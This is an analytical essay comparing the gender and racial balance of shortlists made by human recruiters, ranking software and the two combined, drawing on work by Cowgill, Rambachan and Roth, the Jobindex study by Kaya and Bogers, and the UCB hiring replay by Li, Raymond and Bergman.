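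Recruiters may also choose differently from the software because they notice things that the CV leaves out, use other criteria, or deliberately look for a mixed list. A better-balanced human list could reflect any of these, noise, or a combination. When both groups' scores have the same spread and the same amount of noise, noise moves the ratio towards 1 but not past it, so it can't explain why a recruiter favours the group that the software ranks lower. An employer can also have several recruiters independently draw up shortlists for the same vacancy. If their lists are all well balanced but share few names, noise becomes a more likely explanation, although recruiters with different but sensible criteria would also disagree.

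### Biased scores or different qualifications

Two firms' software could produce the score distributions in the first example for different reasons. At one firm, the scores are accurate and the women in the pool are 0.3 standard deviations less qualified on average, perhaps because past exclusion kept them out of relevant jobs. At the other, women and men are equally qualified, but the software deducts 0.3 from every woman's score. Both firms have the same selection-rate ratios at every cut-off. A third firm would also have these ratios if the gap in qualifications were 0.5 and its software gave women 0.2 too much.

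To tell the firms apart, a researcher needs information from outside the ranking, such as how people perform once hired. Women should perform as well as men with the same score at the first firm, and better than them at the second. This test covers only people who were hired, since performance is not observed for anyone else (the selective labels problem), and it assumes that the employer measures performance fairly.

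Comparing the average performance of all the women hired with that of all the men is much less informative. Lu and Smits show that two groups with identical distributions of true value can end up with different averages among those selected, just because the assessments of one group are noisier. Requiring equal selection rates doesn't remove the difference. In their words, an observed gap "alone does not identify its source". (They are writing about gains from a treatment, but the arithmetic of hiring is the same.)

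### An algorithm trained on biased, noisy recruiters

An algorithm that scores candidates may repeat the prejudice in the decisions it was trained on. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) sets out a model in which this depends on how consistent the prejudice is.

A recruiter can interview only one of two candidates. Type 1 would pass the interview with probability p₁ and Type 0 with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a hidden benefit b from choosing Type 0. This is the bias. A random shock η, with an average of zero, makes Type 1 more or less appealing on the day. The recruiter chooses Type 1 if

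r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

Call the probability of this q. Cowgill assumes that it is at most one half, so the recruiter usually makes the wrong choice.

The firm records an offer as 1 and everything else as 0. A person who failed the interview and a person who never had one look the same in the data. An engineer then trains an algorithm to predict this outcome. With enough data, it gives Type 1 a score of q·p₁ and Type 0 a score of (1 − q)·p₀, and from then on it always picks the type with the higher score. It picks Type 1 if

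q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose Type 1 passes 60% of the time and Type 0 passes 30%, so the threshold for q is one third. Let the reward be 1 and the bias 0.4. Choosing Type 0 is then worth 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to the recruiter and choosing Type 1 is worth 0.6, so without noise the recruiter always chooses Type 0. The table adds normally distributed shocks of different sizes.

| Standard deviation of shocks | Recruiter picks Type 1 | Algorithm's scores, Type 1 and Type 0 | Algorithm always picks | Pass rate, recruiter | Pass rate, algorithm |
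|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 and 0.30 | Type 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.10 and 0.25 | Type 0 | 35% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.24 and 0.18 | Type 1 | 42% | 60% |

With no noise in the recruiter's decisions, the algorithm copies the recruiter, since it has no data on how Type 1 candidates would have performed. With a little noise, it does worse than the recruiter because it is perfectly consistent, so Type 1 candidates no longer get the occasional interview on a lucky day. Once the shocks have a standard deviation above about 0.23, the recruiter's inconsistency has produced enough examples of successful Type 1 candidates for the algorithm to reverse the recruiter's preference.

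A larger difference in ability makes correction easier. If Type 1 passed 90% of the time and Type 0 only 10%, the recruiter would need to choose Type 1 just over one time in ten. Cowgill says that larger biases need less noise, which is true if a large bias means one that hides a large difference in ability. But with ability held constant, correcting a stronger prejudice takes more noise. In the example, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the required standard deviation to 0.46.

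Even a successful correction leaves some bias. In the last row of the table, the algorithm scores Type 1 at 1.33 times Type 0, although Type 1's true pass rate is twice Type 0's. This doesn't affect the ranking when there are only two types, but it could in a real ranking, where candidates' other traits also affect their scores. Cowgill shows that the remaining bias disappears only if recruiters had been choosing at random.

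The model also implies that a common test of algorithms, how well they reproduce the decisions of an employer's best recruiters, can mislead. The algorithm in the last row would agree with the recruiter's past choices only 40% of the time, compared with 84% for the one in the middle row, so an employer using this test would prefer the middle one. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than non-experts but also more biased. If so, their decisions may be poor training data even if they are better on average.

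In this model, "correcting bias" means choosing the more able candidate, whether or not this makes the list more balanced. The recruiter in the last row selects Type 1 candidates at 0.67 times the rate of Type 0 candidates, while the algorithm selects no Type 0 candidates, so the algorithm's list is further from parity. The algorithm's result is this extreme because the model has only two kinds of candidate. Real rankings would be less extreme, but the model does not guarantee that a more accurate algorithm will produce a more balanced list.

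### Why a penalty in the software may still help

Cowgill argues that software that deducts points from candidates with no previous job does not necessarily harm them if the alternative is a recruiter, because the recruiter may penalise the same candidates more heavily.

For example, suppose the software and a recruiter both start from a skills score out of 100 and select anyone whose final score is at least 70. The software deducts 5 points for having no experience and the recruiter deducts 15. A newcomer with a skills score of 80 gets 75 from the software and 65 from the recruiter, so only the software selects them. Newcomers as a group are better off with the software. But it still treats them worse than experienced candidates with the same skills, because it rejects a newcomer with a skills score of 72 and selects an experienced candidate with the same score. Conversely, a group that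 gets a bonus from the software can still be worse off with it if recruiters had been giving the group a bigger bonus.

Cowgill's formal proof shows only that the size of a weight differs from the size of its effect on candidates. In the two-candidate model, an algorithm with a negative weight on Type 1 never selects Type 1, so switching from recruiter to algorithm can't help that type. For the weight and the effect to have opposite signs, candidates need at least one other trait that can outweigh the penalty, as the skills score does here. Real CVs have many such traits, and Cowgill reports that weights and effects often had opposite signs in a field experiment with software engineers.

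Publishing an algorithm's code and weights can show whether it penalises a trait. Determining whether people with that trait would do better under human selection requires a record of what recruiters did, or would have done, with the same candidates.

### Biased outcomes and hidden information

Cowgill's main model assumes that once someone gets an interview, the firm records the result fairly. That may be reasonable in a job such as sales, where the firm can count what people sell, but it is less safe when the outcome is an interview, which is itself a human judgement. In an extension, Cowgill lets the firm undervalue Type 1's successes by a fraction δ, so the algorithm scores Type 1 at q·p₁·(1 − δ). In the example where the recruiter picks Type 1 40% of the time, a 25% discount is enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. If the discount exceeds 50%, no amount of noise in the recruiter's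 choices can help, because the biased records make Type 1 look less able than Type 0 even when both get the same number of interviews.

Another assumption is that recruiters know nothing useful beyond what is in the data, so anything else that affects their choices is noise. In that case, a simple remedy is to record who had an interview and train the algorithm only on those people. With sufficient data, any amount of noise in recruiters' choices would then let the algorithm estimate the pass rates of 60% and 30% directly. But recruiters often know more, because they may have spoken to a candidate or recognised the quality of a project. The people they choose are then not typical of everyone with the same CV.

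Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, work out what follows when a biased manager has information that is missing from the firm's data. Their result can be illustrated with men and women who have identical CVs. The manager learns from a conversation whether a candidate's chance of doing the job well is 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. Each is equally common among men and women, so the average is 55% for both. The manager hires men with a chance of at least 50% but requires at least 60% from women. The firm's data contain the CVs, the candidates' gender, the hiring decisions and the outcomes, but nothing from the conversations.

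| What the algorithm learns to predict | Score for men | Score for women | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 60% | 65% | Women |
| Whether the manager hired the person | 75% | 50% | Men |
| Success, with people not hired counted as failures | 45% | 32.5% | Men |

The first algorithm favours women because the women who met the manager's higher standard were stronger than their CVs showed. In what Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal, the more prejudiced the manager is against a group, the more the algorithm favours it. The other two algorithms reproduce the manager's bias. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers that describe training on human decisions as common in hiring software, so the second row may be closer to practice than the first.

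Cowgill's firm codes its data as in the third row, yet Cowgill finds that such an algorithm can correct bias. The two papers are compatible because an algorithm can inherit some of a recruiter's bias and still be less biased than the recruiter. Rambachan and Roth ask whether the algorithm becomes less favourable to a group as the manager becomes more biased. This also happens in Cowgill's model, where a larger b lowers q and therefore Type 1's score. Cowgill, however, asks whether the algorithm makes better choices than the recruiter it learned from.

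Bias reversal does not make an algorithm fair. The first algorithm overestimates both groups, and it overestimates women more, although they are no more able than men. If managers had favoured women, an algorithm trained on the people they hired would underrate women relative to men. The result holds with some random noise in the manager's decisions, but only if outcomes are measured fairly. It can also fail if the algorithm can neither use gender nor infer it from the rest of the CV.

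Rambachan and Roth tested the mechanism on data from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police searched more than 350,000 pedestrians between 2008 and 2013. They discarded some of the searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the bias grew, an algorithm trained on the results of searches rated fewer African Americans high-risk, while algorithms trained in the other two ways rated more of them high-risk. The test shows that the effect can appear in finite, real data, but not how often hiring software reverses bias, because the researchers created the bias themselves and the setting was policing.

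All these models describe an algorithm trained once on human decisions. If the firm then lets the algorithm choose, the next round of data will reflect the algorithm's own selections. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) notes that data shaped by earlier decisions, whether by algorithms or biased people, can keep discrimination going. This can happen in Cowgill's model because an algorithm that always picks Type 0 produces no further evidence about Type 1 and lacks the noise that might have exposed the mistake. A firm could restore that noise by interviewing a few candidates at random.

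## A live Danish platform: recruiters, recommendations and both together

In theory, either recruiters or the software could produce the more balanced list, so the question needs evidence from real vacancies. Kaya and Bogers made a rare direct comparison at Jobindex, using recruiters' work from April 2023 to July 2025. The recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than they would have by contacting the candidates at the top of the software's ranking. The mix was most even on jobs where they looked at the ranking before doing their own search. The difference between the recruiters and the ranking holds up well under closer examination, but the extra benefit of combining the two is much less certain because recruiters chose when to look at the ranking.

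### How the comparison works

Jobindex is involved in about 15% of recruitment in Denmark, according to its *FairMatch project for fair recruiting*. Its recruiters completed 66,654 jobs with recommendations during the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers excluded jobs that several recruiters had shared, which left 58,765. On those jobs, recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, or roughly 50,000 times a month.

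Every session opened with 100 recommended CVs. Kaya and Bogers chose that number so that a recruiter who relied only on the recommendations would see about as many summaries as recruiters usually viewed, based on logs from 33,569 earlier jobs. Recruiters looked through at least some of the recommendations for 37,070 jobs (63%) and skipped them for the other 21,695. The summaries hid each candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender.

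The logs record whose summaries recruiters viewed, whose full CVs they opened and whom they contacted. The matched-K list, which Kaya and Bogers call "Recommended Top-K", represents selection by AI alone. For each job, it contains as many candidates from the top of the ranking as the recruiter contacted.

Kaya and Bogers calculate one selection-rate ratio for each month. Someone contacted about three jobs counts three times, so the ratio compares the average number of contacts per woman and per man. The main results are averages of 27 monthly ratios.

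Kaya and Bogers call the measure conditional demographic parity, but for the main results the only condition is that the CV was online. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that recruiters passed over qualified women. The ratio also depends on the mix of occupations employers wanted. Kaya and Bogers use the four-fifths threshold only as an illustration, and whether a ratio is just above or below 0.8 means little here.

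Gender is also missing for about 23% of CVs. About 41% have a self-reported gender, and 36% have one inferred from the first name. The name table failed to label only 5.5% of people in tests, but it did much worse on the actual database, where some people leave their name blank or have a name the table lacks. On a list of 23 people, about five would have no known gender. If many of these people are immigrants with names that are rare in Denmark, the results may be weak evidence of how either selector treats immigrant women. The trends were the same when Kaya and Bogers used only self-reported genders, so mistakes in the name table probably don't explain them.

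Kaya works for both Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen, and only he had access to the data. In *AI driven job matching has a bias problem*, a May 2024 article from the university about the partnership behind this research, he said there was "a huge potential for Jobindex' business". Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body, also supported the project. Jobindex sells its recruiters' time, so it benefits from a finding that recruiters with recommendations do best. But the study also reports, against the company's interest, that its own software under-represents women.

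### The main results

The table gives the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

| Set of candidates | Human-alone (skipped jobs) | AI-alone (all jobs) | Human-with-AI (checked jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommendations | – | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Top K recommendations | – | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Summaries viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| CVs opened | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| People contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |
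| Number of jobs | 21,695 | 58,765 | 37,070 |

The 0.710 in the last column is what AI-alone selection would have produced on the checked jobs. Women had fewer contacts per CV than men in all three arrangements. The human-alone ratio was 0.114 higher than the AI-alone ratio, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.001).

On a list of 23 people, the average number contacted, parity would mean 11 women, because women make up about 48% of the CVs with a known gender. Assuming the same gender split throughout, the ratios correspond to about 9.8 women for the human alone, 9.0 for AI alone and 10.1 for the human with AI. Replacing the recruiter with the ranking would therefore reduce the number of women contacted by a little under one per list. The difference is small for any one job, but across the about 26,000 jobs Jobindex handles each year, it would add up to roughly 20,000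 fewer contacts with women.

### Recruiters chose which jobs to skip

This was a quasi-experiment without random assignment. Recruiters chose whether to use recommendations for each job, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The human-alone figure covers only the jobs where they didn't use recommendations, while the AI-alone figure covers every job. A fair comparison would use the ranking's ratio on only the jobs done without recommendations.

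Kaya and Bogers don't report that ratio, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the overall top-K ratio of 0.699 is an average of 0.710 on checked jobs and an unknown x on skipped jobs, weighted by the number of jobs:

0.699 = (0.631 × 0.710) + (0.369 × x)

This gives x ≈ 0.68, which is approximate because averages of monthly ratios don't combine exactly in proportion to the number of jobs.

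| | Skipped jobs | Checked jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |
| Top K recommendations | about 0.68 (estimate) | 0.710 |
| Difference | about 0.13 | 0.144 |

After this adjustment, the recruiters' selections are still better balanced than the ranking's. On skipped jobs, the gap is slightly larger than the published 0.114. On checked jobs, no estimate is needed because both figures come from the same vacancies. Recruiters on those jobs had seen the ranking and still chose a clearly better-balanced group than its top K.

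The case for combining recruiters and software is weaker. In the table of results, human-with-AI selection scored 0.854 and human-alone selection scored 0.813, a gain of 0.041. In their text, Kaya and Bogers give the gain as 0.063, with p < 0.05. The larger figure is probably a mistake, because they report the same difference between human-alone selection and the searches recruiters made after seeing the recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether the gain of 0.041 is statistically significant.

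Even 0.041 may be too high. The top of the ranking was also better balanced on checked jobs than on skipped ones, by about 0.03. Recruiters can't have caused this by choosing candidates more carefully, because the ranking was finished before they saw it. The jobs themselves probably differed, perhaps because more of the checked ones were in occupations with many women. If the mix of jobs raised the recruiters' ratio as much as the ranking's, the recommendations could explain only about 0.01 of the gain, which is well within the uncertainty of these figures.

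The mix of jobs may affect recruiters and software differently, so the true benefit could be larger than 0.01 or negative. Working time might also matter. Bogers and Kaya (2021), in *An Exploration of the Information Seeking Behavior of Recruiters*, observed five Jobindex recruiters at work before the recommender existed. At the time, the company sold a light service, in which a recruiter spent at most an hour looking for candidates, and a fuller one that took three to four hours. If recruiters were more likely to check the recommendations when they had more time, the extra time could explain some of the better balance. The later study doesn't separate the two services.

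Human-alone selection at Jobindex wasn't entirely free of AI either, because the recommendations appeared first on the screen even for jobs where the recruiter skipped them. A glance at them may have influenced the recruiter's own search, or persuaded the recruiter that the list wasn't worth checking. In the second case, recruiters would have been more likely to skip the recommendations on jobs where the ranking performed badly.

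### Reviewing the list and searching beyond it

On checked jobs, the candidates recruiters contacted from the recommendations had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found by searching the database afterwards had a ratio of 0.876, the highest in the study. The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the second figure. This implies that only about a quarter of the contacts, or about six people on a typical list of 23, came from the recommendations, and that human-with-AI selection at Jobindex was mostly human search.

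Kaya and Bogers compare the 0.876 with the human-alone ratio of 0.813 and conclude that seeing the recommendations improved the searches that followed. They call the combination "more than the sum of its parts". But they are comparing part of one group of contacts with all of another.

Suppose a recruiter working alone would contact 20 people about a job. Eight are obvious matches, including three women. The other 12, including six women, take more searching to find. The list has nine women, or 45%. If the software recommends the eight obvious matches, the recruiter contacts them straight away and then searches for the same 12 others. Half of the people found by searching are women, which looks better than 45%, but the final list is the same. Because Jobindex's ranking favours men, taking the best recommendations first could easily leave a more balanced group to find later. Testing whether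 the recommendations helped requires comparing complete lists, and that comparison gives the uncertain gain of 0.041.

Later searches may also be better for reasons unrelated to the software. *From Queries to Candidates* (2025) analyses nearly 18,000 search tasks at a large Scandinavian job portal and finds that recruiters spend more time on each query as a session goes on. It also reports signs that recruiters learn about the job as they search, so they may understand the vacancy better by the time they have gone through the recommendations.

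Many employers ask a reviewer only to accept or reject the names on a shortlist. The most relevant ratio for that arrangement is the 0.791 for people contacted from the recommendations, not the combined 0.854. Review seems to help, since 0.791 is about 0.08 higher than the top-K ratio for the same jobs. But the two groups differ in size, because recruiters contacted only about six people from the recommendations, while the top K held about 23.

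### Differences between occupations

Kaya and Bogers also compared contact rates within 87 job categories, using the people recruiters actually contacted. Men had the higher contact rate in 74 of the 87 categories, or 85%. This suggests that occupational mix does not explain the whole shortfall, because if it did, the ratios within categories would be close to 1.

The shortfall was large in many male-dominated fields. Women's contact rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians, 0.49 times in iron and metal work and 0.37 times in telecommunications. Of the ten most male-dominated categories, only executive management had a ratio above 1, at 1.39. The ten most female-dominated categories were evenly divided between ratios above and below 1. Women had much higher contact rates than men in hairdressing and personal care (3.19) and among medical secretaries (2.43), but lower rates in childcare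 (0.73) and among nurses and midwives (0.87).

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may know that a field is dominated by one gender and try to compensate, perhaps too much. That would fit childcare, nursing and executive management, but not the other nine male-dominated categories, where recruiters contacted women at lower rates than men and so added to the imbalance already in the CVs.

These ratios still don't compare equally qualified people. A category such as "mechanics and auto" can include trained mechanics alongside people with little experience. An automatic classifier assigned the categories, and one CV can belong to several. The figures also seem to group contacts by the candidate's category, not the job's. If so, the ratio in childcare could be low partly because men with childcare on their CVs are contacted about other kinds of work.

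The category analysis doesn't include the top-K recommendations, so it can't show whether recruiters beat the ranking in most occupations or only in a few. An employer that hires mainly electricians can't assume that the overall result holds for electricians.

### Differences between recruiters, and candidates' replies

Kaya and Bogers used a statistical model that grouped jobs by recruiter and found that differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. They conclude that it hardly matters who does the search, possibly because everyone at Jobindex uses the same search engine.

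But 2.7% of the variation could still be important, because the total variation is large. The share of women on a list depends heavily on the occupation and, with only 23 names, also on chance. If that share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across jobs, 2.7% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points between recruiters, which is about the same as the difference between the human-alone and AI-alone lists. The low percentage therefore doesn't rule out that some recruiters do no better than the ranking.

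Kaya and Bogers used candidates' replies to examine the objection that balancing a shortlist might bring in less suitable people. Jobs with a higher ratio of women to men had a very slightly higher share of positive replies (correlation 0.067), and gender balance accounted for about 0.45% of the variation in replies. Kaya and Bogers take this to mean that any trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weak.

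The correlation gives little support for that conclusion. The ratio keeps rising beyond 1 as women become over-represented, so a higher ratio is not always fairer. The correlation is also measured across different jobs. If employers in fields with many women offer jobs that more candidates want, positive replies will rise with the number of women even if balance has no effect on quality. At most, the finding suggests that better-balanced lists did not discourage candidates.

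A reply is also a poor measure of suitability. Kaya and Bogers (2021), in *Effectiveness of job title based embeddings on résumé to job ad recommendation*, explain that candidates may reply negatively because they don't want the job, don't want to work for that company or have already found work elsewhere. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, and the later study reports replies for men and women together. The better gender balance among people contacted may therefore have disappeared or grown by the interview stage.

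### Did closer scrutiny make the lists fairer?

Kaya and Bogers think recruiters produced better-balanced lists because they considered candidates carefully. The ratio rose at each stage, from the summaries recruiters viewed to the CVs they opened to the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers assume the people contacted received the most scrutiny.

The pattern is less clear than this account suggests. On skipped jobs, the ratio barely changed between viewing a summary (0.687) and opening a CV (0.693), and nearly all the improvement came between opening CVs and contacting people. Recruiters opened a median of 16 CVs per job but contacted a median of 21 people, so they must often have contacted people without opening their CVs. The interface makes this easy, since recruiters can shortlist someone by ticking a box in the search results. They may have contacted many obvious matches this way and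 opened the CVs of people they were less sure about.

A simpler explanation is that recruiters removed irrelevant candidates from the search results, and more of these candidates happened to be men. Noise in recruiters' choices could also have moved the ratio towards 1.

Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters tried, consciously or not, to draw up a diverse list. The masking makes this less plausible, because a recruiter working mainly from masked summaries had no easy way to count the women on a list. Recruiters could still have guessed a candidate's gender from details such as job titles or voluntary work, however, and Kaya and Bogers don't say whether opening a full CV revealed the name.

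The earlier interviews don't support deliberate balancing either. One recruiter told Kaya and Bogers that being fair to candidates meant not looking at gender. When the interviewers described a search that put only men near the top, none of the ten recruiters considered whether they could spot such a skew themselves. The evidence is modest because the recruiters were talking to researchers connected with their employer and may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

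Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters learned to work with the recommendations. On checked jobs, the balance of the people they contacted improved over the 27 months. But the balance of the 100 recommendations and of the top K also improved, and nobody retrained the ranking model during the study, so recruiters' growing skill can't have changed its scores. A change in the CV database or in the mix of jobs could have improved both the ranking and the recruiters' choices, even if nobody learned anything. On skipped jobs, the human-alone ratio came close to 1 in the last two months, though recruiters had received no new training that would explain it. The upward trend for those jobs over the whole period was not statistically significant.

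### What the ranking learned from

The ranking may have under-represented women because of its training data. Jobindex showed recruiters names and photographs in search results until September 2021, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model learned biases from that period. *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting* (2023) describes the method, which starts with BERT, a language model already trained to predict whether one sentence is likely to follow another. The researchers then trained it on past matches and mismatches between jobs and CVs to predict whether a CV fits a job advertisement.

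Whether this passes on recruiters' bias depends on what counted as a mismatch. Kaya and Bogers say the training data came from candidates' replies. If mismatches are only candidates who replied that they were not interested, the model learns only from people recruiters had contacted. Rambachan and Roth showed that training only on selected people does not necessarily reproduce the selectors' bias and can reverse it. If mismatches also include people recruiters never contacted, the data would directly reflect any past reluctance to contact women.

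The ranking could also favour men even if recruiters were not prejudiced. In the older Jobindex data, recruiters contacted an average of 18.4 people per job, of whom 2.4 replied positively and 5.1 negatively. If women turned down certain jobs more often because of the hours or the commute, a model trained on those replies would learn to give lower scores to CVs like theirs, even if it didn't know anyone's gender.

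Kaya and Bogers's explanation remains plausible. The recommender was in use by April 2023, only 19 months after masking began, so much of its training data probably predates the change. There is also evidence that masking matters. Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process* describes an experiment in which 500 technology recruiters scored women lower than men when they knew the applicant's gender, but not when they didn't.

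If this explanation is right, the Jobindex study compared recruiters who mostly couldn't see gender with software trained largely on the choices of recruiters who could. The study is good evidence that replacing the recruiters with this particular ranking would have reduced women's share of contacts, but much weaker evidence that people choose more evenly than software in general. Recruiters who could see names and photographs might have had a smaller advantage over the software, or none, and a model trained only on data from after September 2021 might have ranked women higher.

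## Replaying past decisions without human review

Researchers can test a differently trained ranking without changing how anyone recruits. They take the records of past applicants, have an algorithm select as many people as the recruiters did, and compare the two groups. The result, like the top-K lists in the Jobindex study, is a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened if the employer had acted on the algorithm's choices without human review.

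In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) replayed tens of thousands of applications to a large US company. One of their algorithms would have more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, and another would have more than doubled it.

### What the estimate assumes

An AI-alone estimate depends on five assumptions. Some matter for the demographic balance of the shortlist, and others only for what happens to the people on it.

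| Assumption | Needed to estimate balance? | Needed to estimate quality? |
|---|---|---|
| The software selects the same number of people, K | Yes | Yes |
| The same people apply | Yes | Yes |
| The software does not retrain on its own choices | Yes | Yes |
| Candidates respond to invitations as before | No | Yes |
| Later interviewers judge candidates as before | No | Yes |

In a replay, the recruiters' past decisions set K, the length of the shortlist. An employer without recruiters would have to set K some other way, which could change the balance of the list. The applicant pool could also change, because people who know that software will screen them may rewrite their CVs to suit it or not apply. Software retrained on its own selections will gradually rank people differently, so a replay of its first month may not accurately predict how it ranks people in its third year.

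Candidates' replies and interviewers' decisions come after the shortlist, so they can't change its balance, but they do affect how many people the employer hires and whom. Interviewers may raise their standards if the software sends them stronger candidates, because the number of jobs is limited. They can also preserve or undo a shortlist's balance, as with the simulated gender-balanced shortlists in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*. If the software retrains on interview results, these decisions eventually affect the balance of later shortlists.

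### The company and the two algorithms

The Fortune 500 company was hiring for jobs in data science, data analysis, business analysis and financial analysis, and each opening drew about 200 applications. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, without meeting or speaking to them. The rest had a first interview, often built around a business problem, and those who passed met people they might work with.

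The sample contains 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. The company had received 258,527, but the researchers removed duplicates and applications for campus recruiting, temporary jobs and cancelled postings, according to the appendix of the preprint (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024). They trained their algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and replayed the 39,947 that arrived from January 2018 onward. Recruiters had interviewed 2,275 of these applicants, or 5.7%, and each algorithm had to select the same number.

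Li and colleagues matched this number month by month rather than job by job. An algorithm could therefore choose more data scientists and fewer financial analysts than the recruiters did. If the two fields attract different applicants, the mix of jobs could explain some of the difference in balance, as in the earlier example of the engineers and nurses.

One of the algorithms uses supervised learning, which here means that it learns from the known results of past applicants who had an interview. It uses 106 characteristics, including education, work history, race, ethnicity and gender, to estimate the probability that an applicant would be hired if interviewed. "Hired" means that the person gets an offer and accepts it. The algorithm's accuracy is modest. Given one interviewee whom the company hired and one whom it didn't, it scores the hired person higher 64% of the time.

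The other algorithm follows an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. It starts from the same kind of estimate and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. The multiplier of 1.96 is standard for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data still support. Suppose two applicants are competing for one interview slot. Anna has the same degree and career as many past interviewees, and Ben has an unusual background.

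| | Estimated chance | Uncertainty | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Supervised learning picks Anna because her estimated chance is higher. The UCB rule picks Ben because the company will learn more from interviewing him. Once the company has interviewed enough people like Ben, the uncertainty might fall to 0.02. If the estimate for them is still 0.25, their score drops to 0.29 and people like Anna come first. But if the interviews went well and the estimate has risen to 0.35, people like Ben stay ahead because their estimated chance is now higher. The company would not have learned this if the algorithm had always picked Anna.

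The UCB rule has no diversity target, but it tends to give a larger bonus to applicants from racial or ethnic groups with few members in the training data, because race and ethnicity are among the 106 characteristics. Applicants with a rare degree or career also tend to get a larger bonus.

### Who the algorithms would have interviewed

The table shows the make-up of the applicants and of each group selected for interview. The published paper and the preprint report the same main figures. The selection-rate ratios are calculated from the shares.

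| | Applicants | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Ratio, Black or Hispanic to others | – | 0.68 | 0.29 | 2.09 |
| Ratio, women to men | – | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Hired after interview | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

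Recruiters filled 2,275 interview places, about 214 of them with Black and Hispanic applicants. Supervised learning would have selected about 96 and the UCB rule about 553, while equal selection rates would have given about 303. Chance can't explain differences this large. Recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants at 0.68 times the rate of other applicants, which doesn't prove discrimination because the pool isn't limited to qualified applicants. The recruiters' choices can still be compared with those of the two algorithms, because all three chose from the same pool.

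Li and colleagues treat a higher share of Black and Hispanic interviewees as an improvement. However, selection rates across groups are less equal on the UCB list than on the recruiters' list, with the disparity in the opposite direction. Asian applicants do especially badly under the UCB rule, which selects them at only 0.42 times the rate of Black applicants.

Recruiters interviewed women and men at almost the same rate, while both algorithms favoured women. The supervised learning list has far fewer Black and Hispanic people than the recruiters' list, but a researcher who looked only at gender would conclude that supervised learning helps the disadvantaged group. The gender result is the opposite of the one at Jobindex.

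The share of Black and Hispanic candidates on the shortlist also depends on what the algorithms are trained to predict. Li and colleagues used the same company's records to train them on another reasonable definition of success, whether a candidate received a job offer, accepted or not. The share then fell to about 1% for supervised learning and 15% for the UCB rule.

Supervised learning didn't produce the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, at least for Black and Hispanic applicants. One possible reason is that these recruiters, unlike the manager in Rambachan and Roth's model, had little information that the algorithm lacked. The training labels could also be biased, because the company's interviewers decided whom to hire.

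### Hiding race and gender, or setting a quota

Employers may be unable or unwilling to give an algorithm people's race and gender, partly because using this information to score them carries legal risks. Li and colleagues therefore built a version of UCB that left race, ethnicity and gender out of both the estimates and the bonuses. It could still use characteristics correlated with them, such as where someone had studied.

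In the blinded version, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, which is still above the recruiters' 9.4% and very close to the applicants' 13.3%, a ratio of about 1.07. No other list came as close to these groups' share of applicants. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants had received smaller bonuses because being Asian was common in the data. With that information hidden, the algorithm gave more weight to their less common education and work histories. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

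The quota version used supervised learning but reserved places so that the people selected would resemble the applicants. Its estimated hiring rate was about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues attribute this to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, which meant the algorithm had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, even if that batch had several strong candidates or none.

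The quota was also hard to meet exactly because each batch had fewer than six interviews, and 13% of that is less than one person. Rounding up to one person helps explain why Black and Hispanic applicants made up 18.6% of those selected.

The reserved places alone can't explain such a large fall in the hiring rate, though. About 81% of the people selected were still white or Asian. If the company had hired them at the original rate of 32%, the overall rate would have been at least 26%, even with no Black or Hispanic hires. Either the quota version also chose weaker white and Asian applicants, or the estimate is unreliable. The result is therefore weak evidence that quotas reduce quality, especially for an employer that fills many places at once.

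### Retraining when most results are missing

The company recorded demographics for all applicants, so the balance of the lists can be compared. However, the recruiters' past choices could affect the algorithms' lists, because both algorithms kept retraining during the replay and could learn only from those of their picks whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that would select 50 theatre graduates for interview when the recruiters interviewed only five. In real use it would learn from all 50 results, but in the replay it learns from only five, so its estimates stay uncertain for longer and it keeps giving theatre graduates a large bonus. If the recruiters picked the five best, it will also overestimate the other 45.

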